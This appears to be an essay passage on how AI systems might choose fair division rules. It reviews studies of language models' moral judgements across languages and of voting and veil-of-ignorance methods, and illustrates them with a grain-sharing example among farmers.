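*Cross-Linguistic Moral Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same six questions in English and Korean. In one question, it could take $700 and leave another person $200, or give each of them $600. It took the $700 in 36 per cent of its English answers and 92 per cent of its Korean ones. About 27 per cent of people in the original experiment took the $700. The study had no Korean participants, so the difference cannot show that the model was following Korean norms. The model also played one of the recipients, so its answers mix its standard of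 fairness with simulated self-interest.

When the model answered in the role of various professionals, the difference between the languages shrank from 56 percentage points to 9. But it then took the $700 in about 84 per cent of its English answers, which was much further from what people had chosen. So making a model consistent across languages doesn't necessarily make its choices more like people's.

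In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models, in nine languages from Danish to Bengali, to rate how acceptable various acts were. Ratings of private wrongs, including unfair division, varied less between languages than ratings of ambiguous cases involving matters such as tax evasion. The main planned comparison, between ambiguous and explicit cases, was not statistically significant. Among the ambiguous cases, ratings varied least for two that set kinship against merit. How strongly people favour relatives differs a good deal between countries, so the similar ratings may mean that the models miss a real disagreement.

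None of these experiments repeats the luck and merit treatments used with human spectators, so they cannot show how many models would count as egalitarian, meritocratic or libertarian, or whether a model would stay in the same category across questions.

### Choosing a rule without agreement

If neither shared fairness nor a language model's habits can settle the division, someone has to choose a rule. There are several ways to choose one, and each already assumes something about fairness.

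| Way to choose | What it assumes | Whose views it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow local norms | local custom is fair, or at least legitimate | those of the people who shaped the custom |
| Vote or average | each voter's view deserves equal weight | those of everyone who may take part |
| Choose behind a veil of ignorance | a fair rule doesn't depend on knowing one's own position | those of the people who take part, without their particular interests |
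| Let those affected decide and appeal | a fair procedure can justify unequal shares | those of everyone recognised as affected |

An AI that followed local norms would avoid imposing one society's rule on another. But people within a country disagree widely about ideal pay ratios and about how much to favour those close to them, so a national norm would not reflect the views of many people it applied to. Where elders or employers set the custom, following it also gives their views more weight than other people's.

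An AI would also need to know the local norm, and asking a model in the local language isn't a reliable way to find it. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and found that changing the language changed their moral judgements but did not make the underlying moral ideas match the local culture. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared a model's answers in several languages with surveys of the public. The answers varied by language but did not reproduce the moral differences between countries.

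Voting requires deciding who gets a vote. Suppose the farmers compare the rules two at a time, and each household favours whichever brings it more grain. With one vote per household, need loses to both equality and equity by two votes to one. With one vote per person, Carla's household has seven of the 12 votes, so need wins. Averaging the proposals avoids choosing a winner but may satisfy nobody. If Anna proposes 60/40/20, Ben 40/40/40 and Carla 20/30/70, the average is about 40/37/43, which follows none of the three rules.

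Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used players' votes to train an AI system to redistribute the proceeds of an investment game in a way that most players would support. Some players started with more money than others. The system's scheme reduced these initial differences in wealth, penalised players who contributed little, and won a majority against schemes designed by people. But the players were voting on their own earnings, so their votes reflected self-interest as well as fairness. A majority of players who start with less can also outvote one who starts with more.

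Who votes matters even when the voters have nothing at stake. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), MBA students acting as spectators accepted more inequality than other Americans did. If a company asked only its managers to choose a default for its AI, they might choose a more unequal one than its customers would.

People behind a veil of ignorance don't know their own position, so they can't choose a rule to suit it. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who did not know whether they would be well or badly placed were more likely to choose helping the worst-off member over maximising the group's total. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position.

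In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, by contrast, hardly any groups chose to maximise the lowest income, perhaps because they could choose a guaranteed minimum instead. The result therefore depends on which principles people can choose from. The veil also hides who will grow the most grain. People who think a grower deserves more may object that the veil removes relevant information along with self-interest.

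The farmers could also choose the rule themselves before planting, have the AI calculate the shares, and let anyone appeal to a person. People may accept a smaller share because they had a say, which Fehr and Wu call procedural legitimacy. Nobody knows before planting whose harvest will be largest, but Carla already knows that she has seven people to feed.

The farmers need to know how the AI reached its answer to appeal it effectively. Han and colleagues recommend that designers have a model report the criterion it applied along with its recommendation. Carla could then object that the AI had counted households instead of people, and whoever heard her appeal would need a standard for deciding whether she was right. In an emergency there may be no time for an appeal, so the farmers would have to agree on a default in advance. The fourth household, whose crop failed, has no say in the rule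 unless someone first decides that it is affected.
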